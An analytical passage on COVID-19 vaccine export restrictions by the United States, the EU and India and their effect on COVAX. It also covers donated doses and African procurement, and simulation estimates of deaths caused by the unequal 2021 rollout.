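The shortage of bioreactor bags is well documented. ABEC, an American company, supplied giant bioreactors and bags to customers including the Serum Institute of India, COVAX's main supplier. In May 2021 ABEC's vice president said that the company needed 16 to 18 weeks to deliver bags, and that many customers reported waits of 10 to 12 months, presumably at competing suppliers. AstraZeneca had chosen the same equipment and materials for all 20 or so plants that made its vaccine. This helped keep quality consistent but increased its exposure to such shortages, because the plants depended on the same few suppliers.

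The Serum Institute, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence, had no American priority rating, while an American contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, was making the same vaccine on a rated contract. American regulators had not authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine by the end of 2021. About 105 million AstraZeneca doses and 195 million Johnson & Johnson doses linked to Emergent's plant were destroyed because they were contaminated or had expired, so some of the priority inputs went into doses that nobody received.

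On 16 April 2021 the Serum Institute's chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, asked Biden on Twitter to "lift the embargo" on raw material exports, as the Cato Institute recounts. Macron made a similar accusation in May. Bown calls the charge factually incorrect because the United States had kept exporting inputs to Indian vaccine makers. He attributes much of the shortage to the surge in demand and says the ratings were an obvious scapegoat for foreign plants that missed their delivery targets.

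The United States did not impose an embargo, but its policies may still have made the shortage worse. The contracts fixed prices, so suppliers could not charge more for urgent orders and had less reason to build more production lines. Officials also rationed scarce inputs without knowing what foreign plants needed. The head of MilliporeSigma, which supplied such inputs, said it was in nearly daily contact with "colonels and majors" from the American programme over who should get what. In April and May 2021 the United States did ship inputs to the Serum Institute and to the German company CureVac, whose vaccine then did poorly in its trial.

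On 4 June the government removed the priority ratings from the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi contracts. Novavax welcomed the change, saying in a statement quoted by the logistics news site FreightWaves that its partners around the world might get better access to supplies. A company's own priority rating could help its plant in one country but hurt its plants in others.

Bown thinks that subsidies for input suppliers would have done more good than rationing if they were conditional on new capacity. A subsidy tied only to deliveries gets one buyer its inputs sooner by making others wait, whereas new production lines shorten the wait for everyone. In October 2020 the US government gave the supplier Cytiva $32 million to expand, which he considers too little. The government also had no list of the other suppliers on which foreign plants depended.

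The shortage probably slowed the Serum Institute's growth, but it explains little of COVAX's shortfall. The company had made more than 1.25 billion doses of its AstraZeneca vaccine by 26 November 2021, according to Serum Institute of India (2021), and it reached its target of 1 billion ahead of schedule. COVAX did not receive the doses it needed because almost none left India after March.

### The European authorisation mechanism

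The European Union restricted vaccine exports after AstraZeneca announced that it would deliver far less than it had promised for early 2021. On 29 January the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* (2021), which required companies to obtain permission before exporting COVID-19 vaccines or their active substances. The Commission relied on the EU's existing common rules for exports, which allowed urgent measures for six weeks at a time. Its stated reason was that manufacturers might miss their deliveries to member states while shipping doses abroad, "in particular to non-vulnerable countries".

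To export vaccines from the EU, a company applied to the member state where it made them. That state had two working days to draft a decision. If the European Commission disagreed, it had one more working day to issue a binding opinion. Officials could approve an export only if its volume did not threaten the EU's own advance purchase agreements. No permission was needed for doses for COVAX, exports to the 92 lower-income countries whose COVAX doses donors paid for, donations by member states, or shipments to many neighbouring countries. The Commission said "This is not an export ban" in its published answers, *Transparency and authorisation mechanism for exports of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021).

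The only request officials refused was for 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia, a rich country that was not on the exempt list. Italy blocked them at the start of March. By 24 March, member states had approved 380 requests for about 43 million doses, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *EU Announces New Criteria for COVID-19 Vaccine Exports* (2021). The Commission tightened the rules that day, requiring officials to also consider whether the destination restricted its own exports and how advanced its vaccination campaign was. Two weeks later the totals had reached 531 requests and 80.1 million doses, according to The Brussels Times' *EU continues to export vaccines, no new refusals*.

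The mechanism was extended several times and stayed in force until the end of the year. EEAS's *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world* (2021), a release from the EU's diplomatic service, reports that by 12 October officials had approved more than 2,700 requests, covering 832 million doses, and had still refused only one. The blocked shipment was equal to about 0.03% of the doses approved.

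These numbers are good evidence that the mechanism was mostly symbolic. It also failed to fix the problem that prompted it, since AstraZeneca's deliveries to the EU stayed far below what the company owed. The main weakness is that the figures count only requests. A company that expected a refusal might never have applied, and nobody has counted those cases. But if the stricter criteria had deterred exporters, approvals would probably have slowed after 24 March. Instead, the number of approved doses nearly doubled in two weeks.

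The mechanism had some practical value for the EU because it forced companies to disclose where their doses were going. By early March, according to Medical Xpress (2021), the EU had distributed roughly 45 million doses at home and exported almost as many, including over 9.1 million to Britain. The EU wanted AstraZeneca doses from British plants, and these figures allowed its officials to complain about Britain in much more detail.

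The mechanism may also have made restrictions elsewhere look more normal. In April Poonawalla defended India's priority for its own population by comparing it with how the United States and Europe favoured theirs, and Fortune (2021) saw some merit in the comparison. His defence does not show that the mechanism caused India's restrictions, though, and India had a much stronger reason of its own.

### India's halt

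India began exporting vaccines on 20 January 2021, four days after it started vaccinating its own people. It first sent donated doses to Bhutan and the Maldives, then filled commercial orders and supplied COVAX. Chatham House puts the total at 66 million doses to 95 countries. The United States, with a much larger supply at the start of the year, was still keeping almost all of its doses.

India's vaccine exports largely stopped in late March, as infections rose across the country. The government restricted them through export licences. UNICEF told Reuters that COVAX deliveries would probably be late after a "setback in securing export licenses" for Serum Institute doses (China Daily, 2021). A government can stop shipments by not issuing licences, so the Indian measure is harder to document than the American contracts or the European regulation.

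Gavi explained the delays differently to its board and to the public. According to minutes published by Gavi (2021), its chief executive, Seth Berkley, told the board on 22 March that the Serum Institute would be unable to deliver 90 million contracted doses in the coming months "due to export restrictions". Three days later, a public notice from Gavi (2021) blamed the delays on "increased demand" in India and said that talks with the government were continuing. Gavi presumably wanted to avoid offending the Indian government, whose permission it needed.

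According to the same notice, COVAX had received 28 million doses from the Serum Institute and was expecting another 40 million in March and up to 50 million in April. That would have brought the total to as many as 118 million by the end of April, more than four times what it had received. The contract covered 64 lower-income participants, including India. According to Indian export figures, about 20 million doses had left the country for COVAX by mid-April, so the rest of the 28 million presumably stayed in India.

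COVAX's shortfall kept growing. By the time it had delivered 54 million doses to 121 countries, it was 150 million behind schedule, according to Devex. John Nkengasong, who then headed the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, said he did not expect vaccines to leave India "anytime soon". India's export halt also left people who had received one dose waiting for a second. Bhutan had given 90% of its adults a first dose in two weeks, using doses donated by India, but appeared to have found enough second doses only in July, including 250,000 from Denmark.

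In May the Serum Institute said it would continue to "prioritise India" and hoped to resume deliveries to COVAX by the end of the year, according to Devex. In September the government announced that exports would restart. *Gavi seeks clarity as India eyes resuming export of COVID-19 jabs* (Ravelo, 2021) describes Gavi trying to find out what this meant for COVAX. In early October India sent a million doses each to Iran, Myanmar, Nepal and Bangladesh. Shipments to COVAX resumed only on 26 November, the first since April, according to Reuters' *India resumes coronavirus vaccine exports to COVAX* (2021).

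### Whether India's halt clears the rich states

The largest single interruption to COVAX's early supply came from India, which was itself eligible for donated COVAX doses. This suggests that rich states were not solely responsible for the shortfall. According to Bown, the Indian government was also slow to invest in supply and offered vaccine manufacturers no subsidies until April 2021.

Rich states still contributed to what followed, because their earlier contracts had left COVAX with few other sources. Some also bought directly from the Serum Institute. Britain received 5 million doses from it in early March and Canada received 500,000. These amounts were small compared with the 90 million doses that COVAX was about to lose, but they were nearly a third of what it had shipped out of India by then.

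The halt is also relevant to the claim that emergency politics caused the shortfall. India exported freely while infections were low and stopped when they surged, which is stronger evidence that the emergency had an effect than anything in the purchase contracts. But such a visible wave of illness and death would have put pressure on any elected government, however its leaders described it. In April 2021 Indian leaders can hardly have needed the persuasion that securitization theory describes.

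India's case for keeping its doses was strongest that spring, when the country easily met the influenza-season standard that Emanuel and colleagues propose. Delivering 50 million doses to COVAX in April might also have taken half or more of the Serum Institute's output, which averaged about 110 million doses a month between January and November and was probably lower at first. By autumn the same quantity would have been a much smaller share. India also sent doses to Iran and Myanmar in October, which suggests that it could have spared some for COVAX sooner than it did.

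### Which restriction cost COVAX most

Of the three sets of export restrictions, India's halt deprived COVAX of by far the most contracted doses. The best early figure for the loss is 90 million doses, from Gavi minutes written before anyone knew how long the halt would last. The later estimate of 190 million by the end of June matches a schedule of 40 million doses in March and 50 million in each of the next three months. If that schedule had continued until 26 November, the total would have reached about 430 million, roughly two-fifths of COVAX's total shortfall. This is an upper estimate, because the schedule might have changed and COVAX found other suppliers during the year. By November its portfolio was "much more diversified", Berkley said in a statement carried by the Deccan Herald.

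The effect of the American restrictions is harder to measure, because COVAX had no contract for the doses that stayed in the United States. One possible estimate uses Taylor's suggestion that manufacturers set aside 20% of every batch. COVAX would then have received 50 million of the 250 million doses supplied by the end of April. That is almost as many as it had delivered to all 121 countries when it was 150 million behind, but only about half of what India withheld in March and April. This estimate leaves out the effect of the priority ratings on foreign factories, which nobody has measured.

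The European mechanism had almost no direct effect on COVAX's supply, since COVAX shipments were exempt. Gavi reported delays at AstraZeneca's own plants that March, but attributed them to the time manufacturers needed to scale up production. Companies may have sent doses to EU members to avoid trouble with the Commission, but any resulting loss to COVAX would be very hard to detect.

The EU defended itself by pointing to its exports. When the mechanism ended, Stella Kyriakides, the health commissioner, said in the European Commission's *EU replaces COVID-19 vaccines export authorisation mechanism with new monitoring tool* (2021) that "it was never about the EU first" and that the bloc had exported well over half of its production. This record compares well with the American one. But only about 11% of the 1.4 billion doses that the EU had exported by the end of November went to Africa, according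 to European Commission figures, and Japan alone received more than the whole continent. Allowing exports let doses reach the countries that had contracts for them, most of which were not poor in 2021.

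## Donated doses and the African Union's own purchases

Only a minority of African governments had their own contract with a vaccine manufacturer, so in 2021 most of the continent relied on COVAX. After India stopped exporting vaccines, COVAX came to rely on doses donated by richer states.

COVAX's founders had not planned for donations. According to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), COVAX began taking them in 2021, when it became clear that the doses it had ordered would not arrive in time. Donations made up more than half of its shipments that year, and 926 million of the 1.98 billion doses it had shipped by the end of 2023. RTI, an American research organisation, wrote the evaluation for the four bodies that ran COVAX, and many of the people it interviewed worked for them. The evaluation's criticisms therefore probably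 deserve more weight than its praise.

Some donated doses were surplus, and others were bought to be donated. Canada gave away vaccine it had bought for Canadians and no longer needed, while the United States promised in June 2021 to buy 500 million Pfizer doses for COVAX. Governments can plan deliveries of newly bought doses months ahead, but they tend to donate surplus doses closer to the expiry date because they wait until they are sure they have a surplus.

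### Pledges and expiry dates

COVAX had promised Africa 700 million doses by December 2021, according to Strive Masiyiwa, a telecommunications billionaire who led the African Union's efforts to buy vaccine. *Africa’s COVID-19 envoy blasts EU, COVAX over vaccine crisis* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reported that the continent had received 65 million doses from all sources by the start of July, fewer than 50 million of them through COVAX. The United States had promised 500 million doses a few weeks earlier. "We will no longer measure pledges, we will measure vaccines arriving at our airports," Masiyiwa said.

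COVAX sped up its deliveries during 2021. It had shipped only 83 million doses worldwide by June, according to Pushkaran and colleagues, so about nine-tenths of the year's 957 million arrived in the second half. Africa's share of the donations was still small. By 29 November donors had sent the continent just over 90 million doses through COVAX and the African Union's purchasing body, or about seven for every hundred people, and millions more directly.

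Most of these doses arrived at short notice and close to expiry. The African Union's purchasing body, its disease control agency and COVAX complained about this in WHO's *Joint Statement on Dose Donations of COVID-19 Vaccines to African Countries* (2021). They asked donors to give at least four weeks' notice and to send doses with at least ten weeks of shelf life left. They also asked donors to supply syringes and diluent and to cover freight costs, which most had not done.

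To see why ten weeks matters, suppose a country can give 50,000 doses a week and receives 400,000. If they arrive ten weeks before they expire, it can use them all in eight. If they arrive four weeks before, it can use only 200,000 and must throw the rest away, even though its clinics work at the same pace. Someone who saw only the discarded doses might well blame the clinics.

Short shelf lives also changed who got vaccinated. A health ministry official in Côte d'Ivoire told RTI International that some vaccines arrived a month before they expired. To use its first batch quickly, the country ran a publicity campaign that began in the cities. Indonesia sent doses that were about to expire mainly to areas near Jakarta, where they landed, and remote districts lost out. Some surplus Canadian doses expired before any country took them, and about 9% of COVAX's own supply went unused before it reached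 a country.

Some donors also earmarked their doses for particular recipients. De la Torre Velasco, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Covid-19 Vaccine Diplomacy*, note that a government can aim donations at countries where it wants influence, though they found that this gained donors little in the end. Earmarking left COVAX less able to send vaccine where coverage was lowest or where clinics had room for it. It could also fill a country's refrigerators with doses that would soon expire, leaving no space for longer-lasting ones that the country or COVAX had bought.

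By the middle of 2022, direct donations had supplied an average of 15% of the doses in poorer African countries, according to *Equitable Vaccine Access in Light of COVID-19 Vaccine Procurement Strategies in Africa* (O'Hara, Halabi and Egbokhare, 2024). COVAX supplied 66%, including the donations that passed through it. The share from direct donations varied widely between countries and was 76% in Djibouti.

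### The African Vaccine Acquisition Trust

The African Union had never expected COVAX to be enough. COVAX aimed to cover about 20% of Africa's needs, while the continent's goal was to vaccinate 60% of its people. In November 2020 Cyril Ramaphosa, the president of South Africa and then chair of the African Union, set up a task team led by Masiyiwa to find more vaccine. The team created the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust (AVAT), a company registered in Mauritius that bought on behalf of all the member states. UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, helped to run the trust and says it aimed to buy enough for at least half of the members' needs.

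Few of these states could have ordered early on their own. Manufacturers wanted payment in advance, but the World Bank could lend only once vaccines were available, Masiyiwa said. Afreximbank, a trade bank owned by African states, overcame this problem by raising about $2 billion.

Even with money, the team struggled to find a seller. Ndlovu (2021), in *Depriving Poor Nations of Vaccines Was Deliberate, AU Envoy Says*, reports that although Masiyiwa was willing to pay upfront, manufacturers told him in December 2020 that "all capacity for 2021 has been sold". A January deal for 270 million doses fell through, according to Health Policy Watch's *As COVID-19 Echoes the AIDS Pandemic, Africa’s Faith in Global Solidarity*.

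AVAT signed a contract with Johnson & Johnson on 28 March 2021, three days after Gavi announced that doses from India would be late. It ordered 220 million doses and took an option on more. One dose was a full course, so the order covered twice as many people as the same number of Pfizer doses would have. According to UNECA, AVAT eventually bought enough for 400 million people for $3 billion, or about $7.50 each. A two-dose course of Pfizer cost low-income countries about $14.

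The doses came slowly. UNECA (2021) announced a shipment of 108,000 doses to Botswana on 12 August, part of 6.4 million due across the continent that month. At that monthly rate, the original order would have taken almost three years to fill, though the trust expected later shipments.

Meanwhile Johnson & Johnson was sending doses to Europe that a plant in South Africa had filled. This angered people partly because Masiyiwa had complained in July that "not one dose, not one vial, has left a European factory for Africa". That may not have been true even then, and by the end of November the EU had exported roughly 150 million doses to Africa. The South African shipments show that local factories do not guarantee local supply. The United States and India kept doses at home through contracts and export licences, whereas a plant that fills vials for a foreign company supplies that company's customers.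 If South Africa had blocked the shipments, it would have been practising the vaccine nationalism that African leaders condemned.

By mid-2022 AVAT had supplied an average of only 10% of the doses in poorer African countries, in large part because it started late. Donors were also handing out free vaccine by the time AVAT's orders began to arrive, which must have made governments less willing to borrow to buy more.

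### Whether COVAX misled African governments

Masiyiwa blamed rich states most. He called their conduct "deliberate" and said that they had pushed to the front of the queue. But he also said that COVAX had led African governments "down the garden path" by hiding the fact that important donors had not paid what they pledged. He argued that many governments waited because they believed vaccines were coming, and that they would have looked after themselves if they had known about the unpaid pledges in December 2020.

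A Gavi spokeswoman did not address the allegation. She said that COVAX had based its forecasts on the best information available and that the Serum Institute's switch to Indian customers had caused the shortfall. RTI International found that countries did lose trust in COVAX in 2021, mainly because COVAX itself did not know how much manufacturers would deliver or when. If so, its forecasts were overconfident rather than dishonest. Gavi had not been fully candid with the public in March about India's export restrictions, but that was three months after the period Masiyiwa complained about and is weak evidence for his charge about donors.

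A warning in December probably would not have helped much, either. Manufacturers were telling Masiyiwa that month that they had nothing left to sell for 2021, and he said that African presidents with money could not buy vaccine. A warning in the summer of 2020, while Britain and Canada were signing their contracts, would have been far more useful, but COVAX may not have known enough by then to give one.

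O'Hara and colleagues make a broader charge, which could be true even if nobody lied. They argue that the promise of COVAX led African governments to neglect other sources, and they point out that countries which got more of their vaccine from COVAX tended to have fewer doses per person. But countries that could not buy elsewhere would also have relied more on COVAX and had fewer doses, even if COVAX had discouraged nobody from buying. The pattern has exceptions too. Burundi got none of its doses from COVAX and was poorly supplied, while Rwanda got 58% of its doses from COVAX and had almost two per person, well above the average of 0.74. The data also run to mid-2022, when some countries had few doses because they had asked for few. Masiyiwa's account of governments waiting for COVAX is plausible, but these figures cannot confirm it.

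### From shortage to surplus

Supply overtook demand around the start of 2022. COVAX's planners began the year worried about having too many doses, and by the middle of the year they could send every country the number it requested, though often of a different vaccine than it had asked for. From August, countries could ask Gavi for doses whenever they needed them.

COVAX kept accepting donations to keep donors happy, limit waste and obtain the messenger-RNA vaccines that many countries preferred. To make room, it renegotiated its firm orders from 2.2 billion doses down to 1.4 billion, which saved some vaccine from being made and thrown away. But COVAX had cancelled purchases partly to take other buyers' leftovers, and several people interviewed by RTI International wondered how manufacturers would treat a similar buyer in future. A pooled buyer that cancels orders when rich states have a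 surplus may find it harder to get early supplies next time.

Money to deliver the doses came late. COVAX had expected others, notably the World Bank, to pay for transport, training and staff, but the funds were not available when the first vaccines arrived. Gavi opened its own emergency fund of about $270 million in July 2021. By the end of the year it had approved more than $240 million from this fund and a later one, but countries had spent only a small part of the delivery money allocated to them. An official in Cameroon said that payments supposed to take a month had sometimes taken more than four. Gavi eventually raised about $1.6 billion for delivery, which several interviewees thought was more than adequate. The delay did limited harm in early 2021, when there was little to deliver. It did more harm the following winter, because a payment that takes four months has to start in August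 to help with doses that arrive in December.

Donors' choice of vaccine added to the difficulty. The doses the United States bought for COVAX were Pfizer's, which needed ultra-cold storage and special syringes. COVAX and UNICEF supplied ultra-cold equipment to most African Union countries, but Zambian planners still had to consider which areas had it when deciding whom to reach. Somalia relied mostly on a single-dose vaccine and flew it to regions that were unsafe to reach by road.

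Many people also did not want the vaccine. Officials in all six countries that RTI International studied in depth reported hesitancy and misinformation. Most routine programmes vaccinate children, so adults were not used to visiting a clinic for an injection. Demand was strong in 2021 but faded over the next two years as the pandemic changed.

The donors' sense of urgency also faded. By spring 2022 the US Congress had declined to continue funding global vaccine work, according to De la Torre Velasco and colleagues, although a COVAX summit that year raised $4.8 billion in pledges. This complicates the claim that emergency politics caused the shortfall. Alarm may have led rich states to reserve too much vaccine in 2020, but it also helped raise the money for sharing it, and some of that funding ended as the alarm faded.

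### Supply or the capacity to deliver

These problems are the basis of a rival explanation for low coverage, that poor countries could not have used many more doses if they had received them. Pushkaran and colleagues blame rich states' contracts for COVAX's missed target, but conclude that low-income countries fell behind mainly because they lacked the capacity to absorb vaccine. Respondents to an independent review of the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator, the wider programme that included COVAX, gave weight to both explanations. They named too little manufacturing capacity, unhelpful conduct by states and poor "last mile" delivery as the biggest obstacles, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’*.

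The two explanations fit different months:

| Period | Supply | Delivery and demand | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2021 | COVAX ships 83 million doses worldwide | Little delivery money, but strong demand in most countries | Supply |
| July to December 2021 | COVAX ships about 870 million; Africa ends the year with enough for 17% of its people | Short notice, short shelf lives and unspent grants | Supply, with delivery a growing problem late in the year |
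| January to July 2022 | COVAX becomes able to meet countries' requests | 34 countries start the year with coverage below 10% | Delivery |
| August 2022 to December 2023 | Countries receive doses on request | Demand keeps falling | Demand, then delivery |

The 17% figure from O'Hara and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributed to the 2021 shortfall. WHO's target for December was 40%. Africa would have reached 17% if its clinics had used every dose they received, so lack of supply accounts for at least 23 points of the gap. Many African countries had given even a first dose to fewer than 10% of their people. In a country that received the average supply and reached 10%, the other 7 points would come from delivery problems, hesitancy and doses that had arrived too recently to be used. Pushkaran and colleagues give a much higher figure for supply, enough for 36.8% of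 the African Union's population, but they include doses that governments had bought, whether or not manufacturers had delivered them.

The rise in vaccination during 2022 is also evidence against a fixed limit on capacity. In the 92 lower-income countries that COVAX supported with donors' money, the share of people with a completed primary series rose from 28% to 52% between January and November, according to RTI International. That is about 900 million people in ten months. The same health systems could presumably have vaccinated many more people in 2021 if the doses had come.

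The comparison is imperfect because delivery grants and equipment had also increased by 2022, and because the total includes India, which made its own vaccine. By the end of 2023, coverage was 57% with India and 49% without it.

Limited capacity to deliver vaccinations explains low coverage much better in the countries that were furthest behind. In January 2022, COVAX's partners began giving extra help to 34 countries with coverage below 10%. Doses were plentiful by then, yet average coverage in these countries rose only from 3% to 28% by May 2023. Results also varied widely between countries with similar access to vaccine. Coverage rose from 2% to 54% in Tanzania, but a campaign in Cameroon raised it only from 5% to 11%, even though the country increased its vaccination teams from 1,900 to 6,000. A shortage of doses cannot explain that difference, and a shortage of staff does not explain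 Cameroon's result very well either, so mistrust and weak demand are likely causes.

Low demand in 2022 was partly a result of low supply in 2021, however. People who would have queued for a vaccine during the Delta wave had less reason to do so a year later, when many had already been infected. The effect is hard to measure, and low supply was not the only cause. Côte d'Ivoire opened vaccination to all adults after only six weeks because so few people in the priority groups had come forward. But doses that arrived in mid-2022 were a poor substitute for doses that should have arrived a year earlier, even where clinics were ready to give them.

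## What the unequal rollout cost in lives and money

Doses that arrived a year late saved fewer people than they would have in 2021, but nobody can count the difference directly. Epidemiologists estimate it by simulating a pandemic in which more doses arrived, or the same doses went elsewhere, and comparing the simulated deaths with the real ones. Estimates from the two main studies range from 157,000 to 1.3 million lives lost because of the unequal rollout in 2021. Much of that range comes from the researchers asking different questions. A later, far lower estimate of how many lives the vaccines saved casts some doubt on both studies.

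### How a simulation counts lives saved

An invented country of 10 million people, 500,000 of them over 60, illustrates the method. The infection curve is the number of people who catch the virus each month. In this example, 5% of each age group catch it every month for ten months, so half the population has had it by the end. The infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, is 2% for the older group and 0.05% for the younger one. Without a vaccine, 5,000 older people and about 2,400 younger people die.

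If two doses prevent 90% of deaths and every older person has had both before the first month, the vaccine saves 4,500 of the 5,000 who would otherwise have died. The modeller then compares this with a counterfactual in which the same doses arrive later. If they arrive after five months, half of the infections have already happened, and the vaccine saves 2,250 older people. After ten months it saves none. Each month of delay leads to 450 more deaths.

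Protecting the older people takes a million doses, or about 220 for each life saved. Vaccinating everyone else takes another 19 million doses and saves about 2,100 people, or one for every 8,900 doses. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first million doses, provided they go to the older people.

Real models are more complicated, partly because vaccines also slow the spread of infection. Modellers must infer the infection curve from deaths, since countries recorded only a fraction of infections.

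### The cost of missing the coverage targets

In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), Watson, Barnsley and colleagues at Imperial College London modelled the epidemics in 185 countries and territories for the year from 8 December 2020. They used each country's deaths to estimate its reproduction number, the average number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune. This number rises and falls with lockdowns and public caution. They then reran each epidemic with the same reproduction numbers but no vaccine, and estimated that vaccination had averted 19.8 million of the 31.4 million deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

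They also estimated that the world would have avoided another 156,900 deaths if every country that COVAX supported with donors' money had fully vaccinated at least 20% of its eligible population, the coverage that COVAX aimed for. About half of these deaths were in low-income countries, where vaccines would have saved 45% more people than they did. If every country had reached WHO's target of 40%, the world would have avoided another 599,300 deaths, and the number of people saved in low-income countries would have more than doubled. The coverage figures imply that meeting the 20% target would have taken roughly 200 million more doses, and the 40% target about 1.4 billion.

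No country gives up any vaccine in these simulations, so they measure the effect of having too few doses, whatever the reason. Watson and colleagues multiplied each country's actual rollout by a constant, which left its timing much the same. A country that gave most of its doses in the autumn of 2021 gives more doses in the simulation, but still mostly that autumn. In the invented country, a five-month delay halves the number of lives saved, and scaling up a late rollout does nothing to recover that loss. The estimate of 156,900 therefore probably leaves out much of the harm done by late delivery.

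By contrast, the simulation's assumption that countries vaccinated health workers and others at highest risk first, and then everyone else from the oldest down, tends to inflate its estimate of lives saved. Côte d'Ivoire, for example, soon opened vaccination to all adults, and a dose for a healthy 25-year-old saves far fewer lives than the simulation assumes.

Watson and colleagues give a range of 147,800 to 165,400 for the 20% target. This is much too narrow, because it reflects how well the model fits the deaths given its assumptions and leaves out the chance that the assumptions are wrong. WHO and Gavi, which helped run COVAX, were among the study's funders, though the data and code are public.

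### A much lower estimate

In July 2025, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Health Forum* that vaccination averted about 2.5 million deaths worldwide up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million (HealthDay, 2025). That is an eighth of the Imperial total over a period almost four times as long. They estimated one death averted for every 5,400 doses, while the Imperial figures imply one for every 280.

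Some of the difference per dose is to be expected, because by 2024 many doses had gone to young adults or, as boosters, to people who already had some immunity. But extra doses of little value cannot make the total smaller, so the two research groups must also have made different assumptions.

The infection fatality rate is the simplest of these. If it is halved in the invented country, the vaccine saves half as many people. Watson and colleagues found that their estimates rose when they assumed higher rates.

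Their total also assumes that reproduction numbers would have been the same without vaccines. Many rich countries reopened in 2021 because they had been vaccinating people for months, but in the simulation they reopen even without vaccines. In reality, governments would presumably have kept some restrictions, and frightened people would have stayed at home. Part of the 19.8 million therefore reflects the freedom that vaccines allowed rather than lives they saved. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends heavily on the choice of counterfactual, and that the benefits in their model are largest in countries that vaccinated widely and reopened.

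Undercounted deaths affect estimates of the lives saved by vaccines far more in low-income countries than worldwide. When Watson and colleagues used officially reported deaths instead of excess deaths (those above the number expected in a normal year), their worldwide estimate fell from 19.8 to 14.4 million. Their estimate for low-income countries fell from 180,300 to about 20,400, because many of these countries register few deaths. Excess deaths are the better measure, but for countries without records Watson and colleagues had to use estimates from a statistical model by *The Economist*. The estimate of lives lost to delay in the poorest countries therefore rests partly on modelled deaths.

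Europe allows a rough check, since most of its countries keep good records. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported a preprint estimating that vaccines directly saved 1.4 million lives in WHO's European region by March 2023. The Imperial figure for the region is 5.8 million in one year. The preprint covered adults in 34 countries and left out the benefit of slower spread, but the Imperial group attributed only about a fifth of its worldwide total to slower spread, so that omission cannot explain the fourfold gap. But if vaccines saved 1.4 million people in Europe alone, a world total of 2.5 million looks low. The true world total is probably between 2.5 million and the Imperial estimate.

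### Young populations

Low-income countries have few old people, which reduced the total number of deaths caused by waiting for vaccines, but not the number of lives saved by each dose given to an older person. If the invented country had 2.5 million people over 60 instead of 500,000, the vaccine would save 22,500 of them instead of 4,500, but it would take five times as many doses. A young country gets most of the benefit from a small number of doses, so delaying that first small shipment leads to far more deaths than delaying later ones.

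In the lower estimate, by Ioannidis and colleagues, people aged 60 or over accounted for about 90% of the lives saved by vaccines, according to HealthDay. On those figures too, early 2021 doses for the 5% or 10% of an African country's population most at risk would have saved more lives than doses for the next 30%.

In the same study, 82% of the lives saved were those of people vaccinated before they ever caught the virus. Delays before the first large wave therefore do the most harm. Once the wave has passed, many of the people the vaccine would have saved have died, and most survivors have some protection. Even prompt doses would have saved fewer people in countries where the virus had already spread widely in 2020.

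Watson and colleagues assumed that infection was equally dangerous at a given age in every country. They accept that it may have been more dangerous in poor countries, where hospitals have fewer beds and less oxygen. If so, delays in vaccination would have caused more deaths than that assumption implies, which could offset some of the effect of earlier infection.

If the Ioannidis estimate is right and the same eightfold reduction applies to poor countries, missing the 20% target led to about 20,000 deaths and missing the 40% target to about 75,000. The calculation is crude, because the global ratio may not hold in countries where so few people had been vaccinated, but it shows how much the estimated deaths depend on the assumptions.

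### Sharing a fixed supply

Watson and colleagues added doses to the world's supply in their model. Moore, Hill and colleagues at the University of Warwick kept the supply fixed and changed who received it in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). They simulated 152 countries, using estimates of infections and deaths corrected for undercounting. In their fullest sharing scenario, governments pool all vaccine from the start of 2021 and divide it among countries in proportion to the number of eligible people still unvaccinated in each.

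Full vaccine sharing would have saved 1.3 million lives by the end of 2021 and cut deaths worldwide by 13%. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and 25% in lower-middle-income countries, but risen by 22% in high-income countries. Letting countries with many old people keep more doses would have limited that rise to 16%, but also reduced the fall in low-income countries to 30%.

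Rich countries could have avoided much of the increase by keeping restrictions for longer. When Moore and colleagues let donor countries respond to rising infections in this way, worldwide deaths fell from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, a difference of about 3.6 million lives. This larger figure is much less reliable because it depends on their assumption that the virus becomes more transmissible as total infections accumulate, so that holding infections below about 35% of the world's population prevents the Delta variant from arising. But Delta was already behind India's wave in the spring of 2021, a few months after any sharing could have begun. The model also leaves out the economic and social harm of longer restrictions.

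Even the 1.3 million may be too high. Moore and colleagues assumed that 90% of people over 60 and 80% of younger eligible people would accept the vaccine everywhere, and that every country could deliver its doses. They also assumed a fixed supply, which could make the estimate too low, since more sharing might have encouraged governments to pay for more production.

They also tested versions in which a country begins sharing only after it has given two doses to everyone over 65, everyone over 40, or everyone eligible. Full sharing and the threshold of 65 produced the largest gains. Most countries did not finish vaccinating people over 40 until mid-2021 or later, after many poor countries had already had large waves. These results support Bollyky and Bown's compromise of protecting the vulnerable at home first and then sharing. They also suggest that the most harmful choice rich states made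 was to vaccinate their healthy young adults before older people in other countries.

### How many deaths were due to hoarding

| Source | Change to the real rollout | World supply | Additional lives saved by end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Lagging countries reach 20% coverage | About 200 million more doses | 156,900 |
| Watson and colleagues | Lagging countries reach 40% coverage | About 1.4 billion more doses | 599,300 |
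| Moore and colleagues | Equal sharing from January 2021 | Unchanged | 1.3 million |
| Moore and colleagues | Equal sharing, with longer restrictions in donor countries | Unchanged | About 3.6 million |

None of these figures is an estimate of deaths from hoarding. Equal sharing would have taken doses from 75-year-olds in Toronto and Milan as well as from warehouses, and few people would call vaccinating a 75-year-old hoarding. The closest simulation has countries give up boosters and stockpiles, sharing doses only after offering two to everyone eligible. Moore and colleagues judged that this would still have brought sizeable benefits in late 2021 and into 2022, but much smaller ones than early sharing.

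The Imperial figures for the 20% target imply about one life saved for every 1,300 extra doses. At that rate, the 13.6 million surplus Canadian doses that expired could have saved roughly 10,000 people if the same number had reached unvaccinated people in poor countries during 2021. The real figure is probably lower, because much of Canada's surplus arrived after the worst shortages had ended.

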